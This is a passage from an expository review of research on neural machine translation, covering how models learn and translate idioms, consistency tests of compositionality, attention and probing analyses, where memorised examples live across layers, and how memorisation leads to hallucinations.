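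Dataset size had more effect on how well the models recovered. Dankers reports that, at the last checkpoint, the models translated idioms literally in more than 5% of natural sentences when trained on the full dataset, more than 25% when trained on the medium one and more than 50% when trained on the small one. An idiom that occurs 200 times in the full dataset occurs only about three times in the small one. The models trained on the small dataset went through it many more times but kept seeing the same few examples. The experiment can't show whether they needed more examples of each idiom or more varied contexts.

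The evidence for successful learning is also indirect. A translation without the literal keyword may still be wrong, as the omissions early in training show. By the end of training, the models translated well in general, so many of their non-literal translations are probably correct, but the test does not check this. A second check for known good translations, such as "op korte termijn", would be easy to add.

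The natural test sentences and the training data both came from OPUS. The full dataset included those sentences with their translations, while the small one included only about one in 64 of them. Some of the advantage of training on the full dataset may therefore come from memorising whole sentences. The synthetic and semi-natural sentences only partly avoid this problem, because the clauses containing the idioms also came from OPUS. Holding some sentences with each idiom out of every training set, and testing on those, would solve it.

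None of this affects the order in which the models learnt, because a model that memorised the sentences at the outset would never have gone through a literal phase. In a later run with one model per dataset, Dankers compared this order with other scores. With the full dataset, literal renderings fell rapidly between epochs 6 and 20, while BLEU changed much less. Developers often stop training when BLEU stops improving, but a model may still be learning idioms at that point.

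### Idioms among random words

If a model stored "out of the blue" as a fixed unit, like an entry in a phrase table, it should produce the idiomatic translation wherever the words occur together. Dankers and her co-authors tested this by placing each idiom among ten random nouns. The model translated "out of the blue" literally, as "uit het blauwe", which means nothing in Dutch. It translated "in the short run" as "in de korte lopen" and "by heart" as "door hart" ("through heart").

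Dankers counted 18 of the 20 idioms as translated literally, including some where the model left an English word in place, such as "bij dezelfde token" for "by the same token". The exceptions were "come to terms with" and "at your fingertips". The model translated the latter as "binnen handbereik" ("within reach").

Dankers and colleagues conclude that the models translate an idiom idiomatically only in certain contexts and do not store it as a single unit. This dependence on context rules out a lookup that always replaces "out of the blue" with "uit het niets", but the model might still store that translation and use it only when the context supports it. A list of nouns is also unlike normal text, so the model may translate it word by word for reasons unrelated to idioms. Short, ordinary sentences that favour neither reading would be a fairer test.

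Dankers takes the results from complete sentences as a possible sign that the models are poor at using context to tell figurative and literal uses apart. The semi-natural sentences repeat one clause for each idiom, such as "the king that said 'I knew the formula by heart'", whereas the natural sentences vary. After training on the full dataset, the model translated only six of the 20 idioms literally at least ten percentage points more often in semi-natural than in natural sentences. The number was ten for the medium dataset and eight for the small one. However, the repeated clauses also favour the figurative reading, so a model that used context perfectly would translate the idiom the same way in both kinds of sentence. Comparing figurative with literal uses of the same idioms would separate the two explanations.

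### Too little composition and too much

The same models thus compose too little in some sentences and too much in others. Changing "men" to "aunts" in one sentence may change the translation of the next, although nothing in the next sentence depends on that word. In the phrase "in the short run", the model translates "run" separately, although its meaning there depends on the whole phrase. Some models also translated "eggplant" as if it were an egg and a plant.

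The models trained on more data were more consistent in most tests and also translated fewer idioms literally. One of these might have improved at the expense of the other, since a model with many examples could memorise them, while one with few would have to compose in order to reuse words it had seldom seen. Most of the gain in consistency came between the small and medium datasets. For subject nouns in semi-natural sentences, consistency hardly rose at all, from 63% with the small dataset to 64% with the full one.

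The two skills may still conflict somewhat during training. In Dankers's later run with the full dataset, consistency between joined sentences peaked at epoch 6, then fell slightly while the model was still learning idioms. Dankers suggests that the ability to draw on distant context, which helps with idioms and reordering, may make it harder to translate each sentence independently. The fall was small and comes from only one model, so other runs might not show it.

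High consistency early in training can also be misleading. In the synonym test, consistency rose before the models could translate, because they left out both synonyms and produced much the same text regardless of the source sentence. Consistency is informative only once a model can translate reasonably well.

### When both translations are correct

One objection is that a changed translation can still be good. If a model first writes "atleet" ("athlete") and then "sporter" ("sportsman"), a reader loses very little. Dankers et al. call this the proxy-to-meaning problem. Compositionality concerns how an expression gets its meaning, but the tests compare translations, and one meaning can have many translations.

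To see how much this matters, the researchers examined inconsistent pairs by hand. Dankers's thesis describes 1,800 of them, half from the tests with joined sentences and half from the synonym test. For the joined sentences, the differences were of the following kinds:

| Difference between the two translations | Share |
|---|---|
| Only one contains a particular error | 40% |
| Rephrasing, with both equally good or bad | 38% |
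| Different readings of an ambiguous source | 16% |
| Formatting, mostly punctuation | 6% |

In one error, the source contained "the painter that admires her understands the king". After "baker" replaced "president" in the preceding sentence, the model switched between "begrijpen" and "begrijpt", the plural and singular forms of "understands". The singular is correct because there is one painter. The plural may have come from "doctors", much earlier in the text.

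Rephrased translations often had a different word order. When "king" became "father" in the first sentence, "zeker" ("definitely") moved to another place in the second sentence, and both versions were grammatical. In the ambiguous cases, the source allowed two structures. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims …", the clause after "and" can be part of the wish or stand by itself, and the Dutch word order depends on which reading is chosen.

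The objection is therefore partly right, and consistency scores exaggerate how often the models make errors. When models were trained on the full dataset, replacing the preceding sentence changed 53% of translations of natural sentences. If 40% of those changes involved errors, about one translation in five would be affected. The real figure is probably lower, because models trained on more data made fewer errors and rephrased more often.

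But even harmless rephrasing is evidence of how the model works. The researchers looked for a reason behind the changes, for instance whether the old-fashioned "aeroplane" led to a more formal style than "airplane", but found none. A human translator might also vary between "atleet" and "sporter", but here an irrelevant edit determined the choice, and the same sensitivity produced "ezel" for "doughnut". A single word can also separate a harmless rephrasing from an error. "The single largest business establishment" became "de grootste" ("the largest") in one translation and "de enige grootste" ("the only largest") in another.

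The locality problem is harder to solve. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the first half helps show that the dates are fruit. A model that ignored it would be more consistent but might choose the wrong translation. Similarly, "state of the world" and "state of the art" differ by one word, yet a good translator changes more than one word of the Dutch. The right amount of context depends on the sentence, so no single consistency score can be the target for every sentence.

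The synthetic sentences avoid most of this difficulty because they usually contain nothing ambiguous, yet the models still changed between 8% and 51% of their translations of them, depending on the test and the dataset. However, some of these sentences are odd, and models may behave differently on them than on normal text. All the results come from one architecture and one language pair. Liu (2022) has since built versions of the systematicity test for English–Tamil, English–Gujarati and English–German, and others have developed training methods that make translations more consistent. Kumon and colleagues (2024) added an English–Japanese test with new syntactic constructions instead of new combinations of words.

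## What happens inside the model when it translates an idiom?

The English–Dutch models in the previous experiment seldom translated the 20 test idioms literally once they had trained on enough data, but those idioms were all common. In a 2022 study of 1,482 idioms, Dankers and colleagues found that fully trained translation models translated about four out of five figurative uses word for word. The remaining fifth, which the models paraphrased, is the best place to look for stored phrases, because combining the words in "out of the blue" cannot produce the Dutch "uit het niets" ("out of nothing"). The researchers followed these idioms through the encoder and into the decoder, then intervened to see whether they could make the models translate them literally.

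### Sorting 37,000 translations

The models were encoder-decoder transformers, with six layers in each half, that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. Tiedemann and Thottingal trained them on OPUS and released them in 2020. The test sentences came from MAGPIE, a corpus in which annotators marked potentially idiomatic expressions as figurative or literal. For example, "under the microscope" is literal in a sentence about stained samples and figurative in one about Margaret Thatcher's reforms.

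Dankers and colleagues used about 37,000 of these sentences, including some that alter the idiom, as in "the beans were spilled". MAGPIE also supplies the surrounding sentences, but each model received only the one containing the idiom, so it could not use any clues to the meaning from earlier sentences.

MAGPIE has no reference translations, so the researchers again relied on keywords, usually nouns. They collected literal translations of each keyword from the model and from Google Translate, and labelled an output word-for-word if it contained one of these translations and a paraphrase otherwise. The table shows how often the models translated word for word.

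| Use in the source | Dutch | German | Swedish | Danish | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | 80% | 80% | 76% | 82% | 81% | 80% | 76% |
| Literal | 95% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 93% |

The models were 11 to 17 percentage points less likely to translate an idiom word for word when it was used figuratively than when it was used literally. Their use of context may not explain the whole difference. Some idioms are nearly always figurative and others are often literal, so the figurative and literal examples contain different mixtures of idioms.

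One annotator per language checked the labels on 350 translations. The annotators agreed with 75% to 88% of the labels for paraphrased figurative uses, depending on the language, and with 89% to 100% for literal uses translated word for word. The study mostly compares these two groups. Agreement was much lower for literal uses labelled as paraphrases, at 32% to 82%, but this was the smallest group.

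A paraphrase in this sense can still be wrong, because the annotators only checked what happened to the keyword. In Dutch, the model often translated "to boot" as "opstarten" (to start something up) and "take a back seat" as "op de achterbank" (on the back seat of a car). Both are literal mistranslations, but the method counted them as paraphrases because its list of literal translations was incomplete.

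The method can also err in the other direction, by counting a correct translation as word for word. This happens when the target language has the same idiom, because the correct translation then contains the keyword. The 76% to 82% in the table is therefore not an error rate. To estimate how many of these translations were too literal, one would need to know how human translators handle the same sentences.

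### Learning from examples of the idiom

In the 2025 thesis, Dankers made this kind of comparison for Dutch. She took up to 500 sentences per idiom from OPUS, translated them with the model, and applied the keyword method to both the model's translations and the existing Dutch ones.

| Existing Dutch translation | Share of sentences | Model paraphrased | Model translated word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
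| Paraphrase | 54% | 49% | 51% |
| Word for word | 46% | 7% | 93% |

Nearly half of the translations in the corpus rendered the keyword literally, so many word-for-word translations are presumably acceptable. Some of the sentences may also use the phrase literally. But where the corpus had a paraphrase, the model produced one only half the time. Based on the figures in the table, the model paraphrased about 30% of all the sentences, compared with 54% in the corpus. That gap of 24 percentage points is a better guide than the 80% from MAGPIE to how overly literal the model was.

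The result is also striking because the model had probably trained on many of these sentence pairs. Dankers did not have the exact training data, but she used a version of OPUS released around the same time. Having paraphrases in the training data was evidently not enough for the model to learn them.

Quality scores also support this. Where the corpus had a paraphrase, the model's paraphrases scored 27.2 on BLEU and 75.1 on COMET, compared with 19.9 and 66.3 for its word-for-word translations. These scores are only a rough guide, because BLEU undervalues correct paraphrases and, as Dankers points out, COMET relies on neural models that may themselves process idioms too literally.

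How often an idiom occurs in training also matters. A model can translate an idiom word for word without having seen it, but it presumably needs examples to learn a paraphrase. For each idiom and language, Dankers counted the paraphrased translations in OPUS and compared this with the share of figurative MAGPIE uses that the model paraphrased. The average rank correlation was moderate, at 0.44. The true correlation may be stronger, because she searched OPUS only for the idiom's exact standard form and so missed variants that the model could also have learnt from.

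The effect also depended on how consistently the idiom was paraphrased in the corpus. Among idioms whose translations in OPUS were mostly paraphrases, the model more often paraphrased those with more paraphrases in the corpus. Among idioms for which fewer than half of the translations were paraphrases, this correlation was not statistically significant for at least three of the seven languages. A plausible explanation is that literal translations in the training data compete with the paraphrases. This would fit the phrase tables that He and colleagues recovered from a network, which often included only the more probable translations of a source phrase.

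### How the encoder groups the words of an idiom

Dankers and colleagues compared idioms that a model paraphrases with literal uses that it translates word for word, starting with self-attention in the encoder.

Attention from an idiom's other words to its noun was stronger in figurative uses than in literal ones. The difference was larger for figurative uses that the model paraphrased, so the encoder grouped these idioms more strongly than the ones it translated word for word, which were the majority. The pattern occurred in all seven languages, but the average attention weights differed by less than 0.1.

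The words of paraphrased idioms also put less weight on nouns in the surrounding text. The two findings are not independent, because each word's attention weights add up to one, so more weight inside the idiom means less outside it. The surrounding words put almost the same weight on the idiom whether it was used figuratively or literally.

Less attention to the context is surprising, since only the context shows whether "at sea" describes a confused cookery student or a group of sailors. Dankers suggests that the model may not separate the two meanings properly and may instead apply a learnt translation of the idiom more or less regardless of context. But the context must still matter to some extent, because in the experiment with random nouns, most of the 20 idioms lost their idiomatic translation without a normal sentence around them.

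The grouping might have a simpler cause than figurative meaning. Some idioms are longer than others, some sentences alter the idiom's form, and certain idioms occur mostly in one of the groups. Dankers and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on three smaller sets of sentences:

| Sentences kept | Number | Result for attention within the idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom in its exact standard form | 17,000 | Higher for paraphrased idioms, but not consistently higher for figurative uses as a whole |
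| Idioms found in all four combinations of use and translation | 11,000 | Difference even clearer |
| Idioms of the same length and spacing | about 7,000 | Same direction, but smaller |

The second set is the most useful check because it contains the same idioms in figurative and literal uses. It does not fully remove the influence of particular idioms, since an idiom may still appear in 50 sentences in one group and two in the other. Including the same number of sentences for each idiom in both groups would fix this. The third set makes it unlikely that the grouping only reflects the usual attention between nearby words, though the smaller difference suggests that length and distance explain part of it.

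Dankers and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis to measure how similar a noun's hidden state was from one layer to the next. Nouns in figurative idioms changed more than nouns in literal uses, and those in paraphrased idioms changed the most. The gap was widest between layers three and five. Nouns outside the idiom changed by about the same amount in every group, so the result is not due to a general difference between the sentences.

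The evidence so far is correlational, so the researchers next masked one noun in a single layer and measured how much the hidden states of its neighbours changed. Masking an idiom's noun affected the idiom's other words most when the idiom was used figuratively and the model had paraphrased it. Masking a noun in the surrounding text affected idioms less when they were used figuratively than when they were used literally. Both results match the attention weights and show that the weights affect the hidden states.

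The changes were small, which is unsurprising because the mask blocked access to only one word in one layer. In the Dutch model, the similarity between the states with and without the mask stayed at around 0.95 or higher for words within the idiom, and above 0.99 when the masked noun was outside it.

### The decoder draws less on the idiom

To study the decoder's cross-attention, Dankers and colleagues used an alignment program to match part of each paraphrase with the idiom's noun. For example, it matched "niets" ("nothing") with "blue" in "out of the blue", and "hoofd" ("head") with "heart" in "by heart".

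The researchers checked the most common matches for Dutch, which covered 48% of the aligned paraphrases, and found them all reasonable. But the analysis leaves out paraphrases without a counterpart for the noun, so it may be of little use for understanding the freest translations, such as "stierf" ("died") for "kicked the bucket", where no Dutch word corresponds to "bucket" alone.

When the decoder produced the matched word of a paraphrase, it put less weight on the idiom's noun than it did for literal uses. Some of that weight went to the idiom's other words, but more went to the end-of-sentence token, which marks where the source sentence stops and has no meaning of its own. This also held for all seven languages.

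The attention formula may explain why a model attends to a token with so little content. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so an attention head can't ignore the whole source, but it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero and so add little to the decoder's state. Suppose the value vector for "blue" has length 2 and the one for the end-of-sentence token has length 0.1. With all its weight on "blue", the head adds a vector of length 2. With a weight of 0.3 on "blue" and 0.7 on the end-of-sentence token, it adds vectors of length 0.6 and 0.07.

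There is some evidence that models do this. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT in 2019, where many heads attended to a token that separates pieces of text. That token mostly attended to itself, which counts against the idea that it gathers information about the whole text, and attention to it had little effect on the output. Dankers also cites a 2021 study of cross-attention in translation models, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the length of the value vectors and concluded that attention to the end-of-sentence token limits how much the decoder takes from the source.

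On this basis, Dankers and colleagues proposed that the encoder signals that a phrase is figurative, while the decoder retrieves the paraphrase and writes it much as a language model would. In the corresponding passage of her thesis, Dankers writes only that the decoder is more "detached" from the encoder when it paraphrases, and that the attention pattern "could" mean that the decoder collects less information. But in her conclusion to the chapter, she repeats the stronger claim that the decoder determines the meaning of figurative phrases more independently.

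The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The decoder must use the source to identify the idiom, or it could not choose "uit het niets" over any other Dutch phrase. The measurement is from the point when the decoder produces "niets", after it has written "uit het", so it may have taken what it needed from the source one or two tokens earlier. Because the encoder has grouped the idiom, the states of "out" and "of" may also contain information about "blue", and the decoder could recognise the idiom without attending much to "blue" itself.

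Researchers could check the first possibility by measuring cross-attention at every token of the paraphrase. Measuring the length of the value vectors in the same sentences would also help, because the earlier studies did not focus on idioms. Dankers acknowledges that she and her colleagues examined only cross-attention in the decoder and that its causal role is still untested. Later work suggests that the pattern may not be unique to idioms.

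### Turning paraphrases into literal translations

Before intervening, Dankers and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish figurative from literal uses based on the encoder's hidden states. The probes did better with each encoder layer, although Dankers notes that the gains were smaller in the highest layers. They did better than chance even on the input vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding sentence. The test idioms were new to the probes, so certain kinds of words must be a clue that a phrase is figurative, whatever the context.

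The researchers then applied amnesic probing, with 50 probes, to the states of the idiom's words while the model translated sentences in which it had previously paraphrased the idiom. In trials on a separate set of idioms, intervening in the lower part of the encoder worked best, and including the sixth layer made the method much less effective. For the main experiment, they altered the input vectors and the first four layers.

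After the intervention, the translations of some idioms became recognisably literal. The model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" into Dutch with an ordinary phrase for disagreeing, but now it wrote "we zien geen oog tegen oog" ("we see no eye against eye"). In Danish, its translation of "across the board" changed from "over hele linjen" ("over the whole line") to "på tværs af bestyrelsen", which refers to a board of directors.

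For each idiom, the researchers calculated the percentage of paraphrases that became word-for-word translations, then averaged these percentages across all idioms. As a control, they repeated the procedure with probes trained to detect whether an idiom's words were more or less frequent than average.

| Target language | Paraphrases that became literal after removing information about figurative use | After removing information about word frequency |
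|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
| Danish | 32% | 27% |
| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

The control was nearly as effective as the main intervention, averaging 31% against 35% across the seven languages, and it was equally effective for German and Swedish. Dankers and colleagues take this as a sign that idiomatic translations are brittle, since the model falls back on a literal translation when it loses either kind of information.

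The control also leaves the cause of the change unclear. Word frequency and figurative use may overlap in the hidden states, so that removing one removes part of the other. Or removing almost any 50 directions from the idiom's states might destroy about a third of the paraphrases. Removing 50 random directions would distinguish these explanations. Overlap would be more likely if the paraphrases stayed intact. If just as many changed, the probes would provide very little evidence about figurative meaning.

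The experiment does show that the decoder sometimes needs something from the encoder's states for the idiom's words to produce a paraphrase. When the researchers altered only those states, about a third of the paraphrases disappeared. We don't know what the decoder needed from them, but this is another reason to doubt that it retrieves the phrase largely by itself.

Dankers and colleagues found that when the Dutch translation changed, the idiom's words attended less to each other and interacted more with the context, as in literal uses. They take this to confirm a causal connection between attention and paraphrasing, a claim Dankers repeats in slightly weaker form. But the intervention changed the hidden states, from which the model computes its attention weights, so the weights and the translation could both have changed without one affecting the other. To test the connection, researchers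 would have to alter the attention between the idiom's words directly and see whether the paraphrase disappears.

The intervention left most of each sentence unchanged. BLEU scores comparing the translations before and after it ranged from 68 to 78, which Dankers regards as evidence that it affected only the idiom. One of her examples suggests that the effect sometimes spread further. In the Spanish translation of "Then, brisk again, 'I'll bear it in mind'", "rápido" ("quick") also changed to "anímate" ("cheer up"). The idiom itself changed from "lo tendré en cuenta" to the more literal "lo tendré en mente", which is still acceptable Spanish, so becoming more literal did not always make a translation worse.

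It is also unclear what the main probes learnt to detect. In both the main text and the appendix of the 2022 paper, Dankers and colleagues write that the probes separated figurative idioms that the model paraphrased from figurative idioms that it translated word for word. In the thesis, Dankers writes that the second group consisted of *literal* uses translated word for word. Both accounts give the same success rates, so they presumably describe the same experiment. The code that Dankers and colleagues released includes a folder for this experiment, and the scripts that prepare the probes' training data should show which account is correct.

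If both groups were figurative, the probes were trained to distinguish idioms that the model paraphrases from idioms that it does not. If the second group was literal, the probes could also have succeeded by distinguishing figurative from literal meaning. The frequency control would weaken the causal claim in either case.

On average, between 60% and 73% of the paraphrases survived the intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may encode figurative use in a form that linear probes can't fully detect. Dankers adds that the decoder might recover the missing information, perhaps from the unaltered words around the idiom. The experiment also tested only whether the researchers could destroy a paraphrase. Turning a word-for-word translation into the correct paraphrase would be stronger evidence that they had found the relevant information. Many kinds of damage can make a model lose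 a stored translation, but it is unlikely to produce "uit het niets" by accident.

### Where is the translation stored?

Dankers concludes that memory for idioms is spread over many layers. Paraphrased idioms already stand out in the attention weights of the first layer, the changes in their hidden states differ most from those of literal ones between layers three and five, and probes do best at the top. Dankers compares her findings with an earlier study of other memorised examples, which tested the role of each layer more directly.

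Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied text classification, not translation. Research on images had led to a common view that lower layers learn general features and higher layers memorise exceptions. To test this on language, Dankers and Titov gave a randomly chosen wrong label to 15% of the training examples in 12 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. A model can only learn that "I love that you found a new job" is negative by memorising the example. They trained four small pretrained language models of 12 layers each, including BERT, until the models had learnt nearly all the wrong labels.

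They also trained matching models on the correct labels, then replaced a layer of the first model with the same layer from the second to see whether the first model still gave the wrong answers. In a related test, they reset some layers to their state before this training, retrained them on only the correctly labelled examples, and checked whether the model gave the wrong labels again.

For most combinations of model and task, swapping even the most important layer reversed fewer than 15% of the memorised labels. Dankers and Titov had to swap between seven and ten layers to reverse all the memorised labels in the two tasks they describe in detail. On average, the swaps caused errors on only 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples, so the models had not stopped working.

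To compare tasks, they calculated a centre of gravity over the 12 layers:

$$\text{centre}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\alpha_i\, i$$

Here α_i is the relative importance of layer i, and the twelve values add up to one. If all layers mattered equally, the centre would be 6.5. The results were generally close to the middle but leaned towards the earlier layers, the opposite of what the common view predicts.

Dankers and Titov also followed the mislabelled examples through the layers. For each layer, they found the average hidden state of examples with the original label, c_old, and of examples with the new label, c_new. They then measured how far the state h of a mislabelled example lay from the new group, as a fraction of the distance between the two averages:

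$$d(h)=\frac{(h-c_{\text{new}})\cdot(c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}})}{\lVert c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}}\rVert^{2}}$$

A value of 1 means the example is level with its original class, and 0 means it is level with the class of its wrong label. The examples moved gradually from 1 to 0, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented this in every task, while replacing the top six prevented it in only a few. The researchers' explanation is that an intervention works better before the hidden state has moved too far.

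The better a model did on new examples of a task, the later its mislabelled examples crossed the halfway point, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across all four models. So the idea that models generalise first and memorise later holds to some extent for tasks they have learnt well. In a larger, 24-layer model, memorisation was again gradual, but the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

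The resemblance to idioms is limited. In both studies, the exceptions became distinct gradually, and interventions worked best in the lower layers. However, an intervention in a lower layer can work well just because all the higher layers depend on it, so its success does not show that the memory is stored there.

Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models in which training on the mislabelled task could change only two layers. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified one of those layers as the most important, while probes did so in just over 60% of cases. The probe scores in the idiom study are therefore weak evidence about where the model stores a translation, even if they show where figurative use is easy to detect.

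Memorising a random wrong label also differs from memorising an idiom. To memorise the label, the model has to recognise one particular text as a whole, whereas an idiom recurs in many sentences, and the model has to recognise the phrase and translate it to suit each one. Dankers and Titov warn that mislabelled examples may not behave like natural exceptions, such as a sarcastic remark whose sentiment is the opposite of what its words suggest.

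Finally, their models only had to choose a label, whereas a translation model has a decoder that must write the phrase. The encoder may recognise "out of the blue" while the link to "uit het niets" is stored in the decoder, for example in its feed-forward networks. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical translation models, one with the idiom's usual Dutch translations and one with literal translations, then swapping encoder and decoder layers between them. If the idiomatic translation followed the decoder layers, that would be much better evidence of where it is stored than the attention patterns are.

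## When does the model follow its memory instead of the source sentence?

A translation model bases each new word on the source sentence and on the target words it has already produced. It needs the source to choose "stierf" ("died") after "opa" ("grandpa"), but it could often guess "niets" ("nothing") after "uit het" ("out of the") from the Dutch alone. A model that relies too heavily on its own earlier words can produce a hallucination, a fluent translation detached from the source sentence. Memory can also cause errors while the model is using the source, because the first few source words may be enough to trigger a translation memorised in training.

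### How much of each word comes from the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the prefix, the target tokens produced so far. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the tokens that contributed to it. They started from the score of the most probable next token and worked back through the decoder. At every decoder layer, some of the relevance passes through cross-attention to the encoder, and they traced that part back to the source tokens. The rest goes to the prefix. Leaving aside a constant term, their version of the method divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions only, so three units that contributed 3, 1 and −2 receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing.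 They chose this rule after inspecting plots of the contributions, because also counting negative contributions gave patterns they considered unreasonable. The exact size of the source share is therefore less informative than whether it rises or falls.

Voita et al. (2021) trained English–French transformers on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. For each predicted token, they measured the share of relevance that came from the source sentence rather than the prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. Averaged over 1,000 test pairs of the same length, the source share fell as the translation progressed, with a large drop at the token that ends the sentence. They suggest that a longer prefix makes it easier to tell which source words to use next, but the model also has to make the next word fit the prefix. Part of the decline could have a simpler cause, since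 a longer prefix has more tokens to share the relevance.

Models with more training data drew more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. This is the opposite of what one would expect if memorising more phrases made models rely less on the source. In the English–Dutch experiments described earlier, models with more data also translated fewer idioms literally. The studies used different models, and the French one did not examine idioms, but together they suggest that a model can learn more phrases without relying less on the source. The fall and recovery of the source share, mentioned above, end fairly early in training. After about 20,000 batches, the model draws on nearly the same tokens as it does at the end.

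The source share also depends on the prefix. When Voita and colleagues gave the decoder the beginning of a human translation, it drew less on the source than when it continued its own translation. Human translations tend to have rarer words and more changes in word order, so a lower source share can just be a sign of a freer translation.

To simulate a hallucination, they gave the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source share fell sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. In *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, Voita takes this to mean that the model cannot recover. But the experiment does not quite test recovery, because the entire prefix at each position came from the unrelated sentence. The model never generated its own continuation after a single wrong token.

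One possible cause of hallucinations is exposure bias. During training, the prefix always comes from the correct translation, but in use it comes from the model and may contain mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations that the model has produced. When given unrelated prefixes, a model trained this way kept the highest source share of the models tested. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training also raised the share, while doing the same to the source tokens lowered it. Wang and Sennrich had already found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, which is consistent with the higher source share.

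### A second measure

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, proposed another way to compute the shares, called ALTI+. The output of an attention step is, apart from constant terms, a sum of vectors, one for each token it draws on. ALTI+ gives the largest share to the vector closest to that output. For an output y and vectors v₁ to v_n,

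$$c_i=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-v_i\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_{k}\max\left(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-v_k\rVert_1\right)}$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Suppose the output (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1). The sum for the output is 6, and the two vectors lie at distances of 2 and 4 from it. The numerators are therefore 4 and 2, which gives shares of two thirds and one third. To combine the layers, ALTI+ multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to the output and adds up the paths.

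Ferrando and colleagues tested the cross-attention shares of a German–English transformer against word alignments made by people. The shares had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw attention weights. This is some evidence that the shares identify the relevant source words better, although the model may not rely on the same words that a person would align.

The two measures give similar results for disturbed prefixes. Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and looked for cases where BLEU fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source share was much lower in these induced hallucinations than in normal translations.

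They may also agree about the effect of the amount of training data. In a multilingual model, the source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have little training data, than into French or Spanish. However, these languages also differ in other ways. A tokeniser may split Zulu words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often predictable from the earlier ones, which could also lower the source share.

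The results for the source's end-of-sentence token are harder to reconcile. With relevance propagation, this token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. With ALTI+, its vector contributed almost nothing in cross-attention, even where it had a large attention weight. The two methods measure slightly different things. Voita and colleagues traced relevance back to the input, so the token's contribution can include information about where the sentence ends that the encoder has spread to the states of other words. In the German–English model, only 41% of a typical final encoder state came from the token at its own position.

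In the idiom experiments, the decoder attended less to an idiom's noun and more to the end-of-sentence token when it wrote a paraphrase. Using ALTI+, Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention this token received, the more the decoder drew on the prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had earlier found the same shift of attention for particles and for the last pieces of words, which also depend heavily on what comes before them. The pattern at "niets" may therefore occur near the end of any predictable sequence, without a special mechanism for idioms.

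Neither measure explains why a model prefers one word to another. Voita and colleagues traced only the score of the highest-scoring word, and ALTI+ stops before the layer that scores the vocabulary. If "bucket" helps "stierf" get the highest score mainly by lowering the score of "schopte" ("kicked"), neither method measures that effect.

### When part of the source is enough

In extractive memorisation, the model responds to only part of the source sentence. Raunak and Menezes showed this with sentences like the one about studying in Peru, whose translation stayed the same when they changed the words at the end. In all 520 memorised sources, they replaced one word at a time with a plausible substitute generated by BERT. When the replaced word came after the part of the sentence needed to produce the translation, the translation stayed exactly the same 52% of the time, compared with 17% for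 words within that part and 8% for the first word. Some of the unchanged translations may be correct, since the substitute can be a synonym.

Three other models memorised more pairs than the English–German model, which memorised 174 of 100,000 pairs that occurred once. In samples of the same size, the counts were 278 for a small Turkish–English model, 527 for Russian–English and 558 for English–Russian.

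The same error can occur in different systems, presumably because they learnt from similar data. In October 2022, Google Translate correctly translated "ladies and gentlemen" in a formal greeting as "meine Damen und Herren", but it gave the same German for "ladies and CEOs" and "ladies and doctors". Bing Translator translated "our team is happy to be educated" as the stock German sentence meaning that a team is at your disposal. Raunak and Menezes found these cases by hand and do not report how often they occur. A translator ought to know a formulaic greeting like "ladies and gentlemen" by heart, but the model is wrong to use the memorised translation when the source words are different.

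Memorised translations are not always worse than others. For pairs that occurred once, the memorised ones scored 32.8 on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, against 42.9 for the whole sample. For pairs that occurred twice, the memorised ones scored slightly higher, at 62.6 against 60.6.

Adding a symbol to the start of the source sentence often restored a normal translation. Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark, the best of five symbols they tried, before each memorised sentence and removed it from the output. The model had translated "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" as "Viktor Emanuel II.", omitting the country, but now translated it as "Viktor Emanuel II von Italien". The translation changed for 339 of the 520 sentences, and the average score for these rose from 54.6 to 84.0. A model that has memorised a faulty translation can evidently still compose a better one.

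### When disturbing a memory causes a hallucination

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also inserted a token at the start of memorised sentences, and many of the translations turned into hallucinations.

One study measured counterfactual memorisation on a small German–English dataset of 160,000 pairs, using ten models that each trained on about 101,000 of them. The measure used the overlap between a model's own translation and the target, rather than token probabilities. The researchers then took the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common tokens in turn to the start of every source sentence. They counted a hallucination when the original translation was at least roughly right and the new one had almost no overlap with it.

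At least one of the 30 tokens caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the random ones. The gap depended on the measure of memorisation. The counts were 42 and 2 with BLEU instead of a character-based score, and 8 and 4 when only an exact reproduction of the whole target counted as memorised.

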